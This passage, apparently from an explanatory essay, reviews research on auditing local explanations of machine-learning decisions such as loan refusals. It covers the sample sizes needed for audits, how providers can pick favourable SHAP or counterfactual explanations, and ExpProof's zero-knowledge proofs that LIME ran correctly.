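All of these tests require the model, or at least its predictions for many people. A loan applicant gets only one decision and one explanation. Günther and colleagues mention that Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by such decisions a right to an explanation. They doubt that current methods would be appropriate under this law, because recipients learn nothing tangible from an explanation unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable.

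Applicants could, however, pool what they have been told. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many applicants an audit would need. Their auditor sees $n$ randomly drawn people, along with the yes-or-no decision and explanation each received, but cannot query the model further. An explanation consists of a region $R_x$ around person $x$ and a simple rule $g_x$ that is supposed to agree with the model there. A LIME attribution roughly fits, with a linear function as the rule. Shapley values don't, because it is unclear what region or rule they correspond to.

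The error of one explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule and the model disagree. The auditor chooses a limit $\gamma$, such as 10%, and wants to estimate the proportion of explanations whose error is at least $\gamma$. The estimate requires several people in the same region. If a region contains one applicant in 1,000 and 500 applicants pool their letters, an average of 0.5 applicants will fall in it, too few to tell whether the rule holds. With 100,000 applicants, about 100 will fall in it, which is enough.

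Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population in the smallest region, and $\epsilon$ the larger of the two error margins that the auditor allows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that for any auditing method, there are a model and an explainer for which the estimate will be outside these margins at least a third of the time if

$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\epsilon \, \lambda^{1 - c_1 \epsilon}},$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small $\epsilon$, the number of people needed is therefore roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, so regions half the size require about twice as many people. They also describe a method that succeeds with roughly $1/\lambda$ people, which means that the size of the regions really is the main obstacle.

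The regions can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with data on three nested spheres, where the model predicts no on the middle sphere and yes on the other two. If an explanation for a point on the outer sphere consists of a ball and a linear rule, then either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data, where $d$ is the number of features. That limit is one data point in 2,187 with eight features, and one in more than a billion with 20.

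Real applicants don't lie on spheres, and the theorem about $n$ is a worst case, so some explanations will be easier to audit than this suggests. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect Anchors to be auditable on tables with few features. This explainer gives a range for each feature within which the prediction mostly stays the same, and is designed to make these ranges wide.

In other ways the theorem makes auditing look easier than it is. It assumes that everyone knows the region their explanation applies to, but people who receive a LIME attribution usually get only the scores. A provider can also make the audit harder by shrinking the regions. In the extreme case, a region contains only the applicant, and the rule "people exactly like you are refused" has zero error but explains nothing. Even a successful audit shows only that the rules match the model, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg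 consider necessary but not sufficient for trusting a provider.

A single recipient ($n = 1$) can check that the rule gives the decision in the letter, but nothing else about how the model behaves unless the provider discloses more.

### Providers who want a particular answer

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that whoever provides an explanation often has a reason not to get it right, which makes an explanation that can't be checked harder to accept. When a bank refuses a loan, for example, the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision in court, so the bank would rather give one that nobody can contest. By contrast, when a company builds a tool for detecting skin cancer together with the doctors who will use it, both sides want the most informative explanation.

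The bank can do this without lying, because it can choose from many defensible explanations. It picks the explainer, the settings and the baseline data. Suppose its model adds an applicant's income to their years at the current address, both suitably scaled, and an applicant has 2 for income and 1 for address. If the average for all applicants is $(3, 1)$, the Shapley values are $(-1, 0)$, and the explanation is low income. If the bank instead compares the applicant with people from the same district, whose average is $(2, 3)$, the values are $(0, -2)$, and the explanation is a recent move. Both attributions are exact, and a bank that didn't want to discuss how it treats people on low incomes could send the second.

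The bank also chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that agreed on 94% of their predictions. Even when the two models agreed about a patient, their SHAP attributions could differ. The bank could also choose any of the available counterfactual explanations, which are statements such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been 10,000 euros higher". On a standard credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different explanations of this kind for each person, all of them true.

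An outside examiner is in a better position than the applicant, but Bordt and colleagues think that examiners should ignore the bank's explanations too. To check whether an explanation is related to the model at all, an examiner must be able to run the model on chosen inputs, and an examiner who can do that can test directly whether the model treats men and women differently. Even with the source code and the training data, an examiner could only confirm that the bank had run its chosen explainer properly, because there is no agreed correct attribution to compare the result with.

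The argument is convincing about explanations that the bank selects, but it doesn't show that explainers are useless to an examiner. An examiner could run LIME independently to get ideas about what to test, much as the students who saw LIME's attributions noticed the snow behind the wolves. Bordt and colleagues allow for this when they say that an examiner's tests may resemble explainers, as long as the examiner designs them. They also accept that explainers can be valuable where everyone wants the same thing, such as when developers look for faults in their own model.

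### Proof that the explainer ran correctly

Cryptography can restrict how the bank produces explanations. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets one customer verify one explanation while the model stays secret. Before it receives any applications, the bank publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can fix LIME's settings in the same way. With each decision, the bank sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the customer that LIME's scores were correctly calculated from the committed model without revealing anything else about the weights. The bank and the customer each contribute a random number to the choice of LIME's altered copies, so the bank can't keep drawing new samples until it likes the result.

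For neural networks on three standard datasets, the bank needed at most a minute and a half to produce a 13-kilobyte proof, which the customer could check in 0.12 seconds. This is much more practical than pooling letters from thousands of applicants, which Yadav and colleagues regard as infeasible for individual customers. The proof would prevent a bank from using one model for its decisions and a more acceptable one for its explanations, or from changing LIME's settings for particular applicants.

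However, the bank chooses the explainer, the settings and the model before committing to them, and the proof shows only that the scores were calculated correctly. If the bank committed to one of the models whose use of a protected feature LIME fails to detect, LIME's scores would be misleading, but the proof would still be valid.
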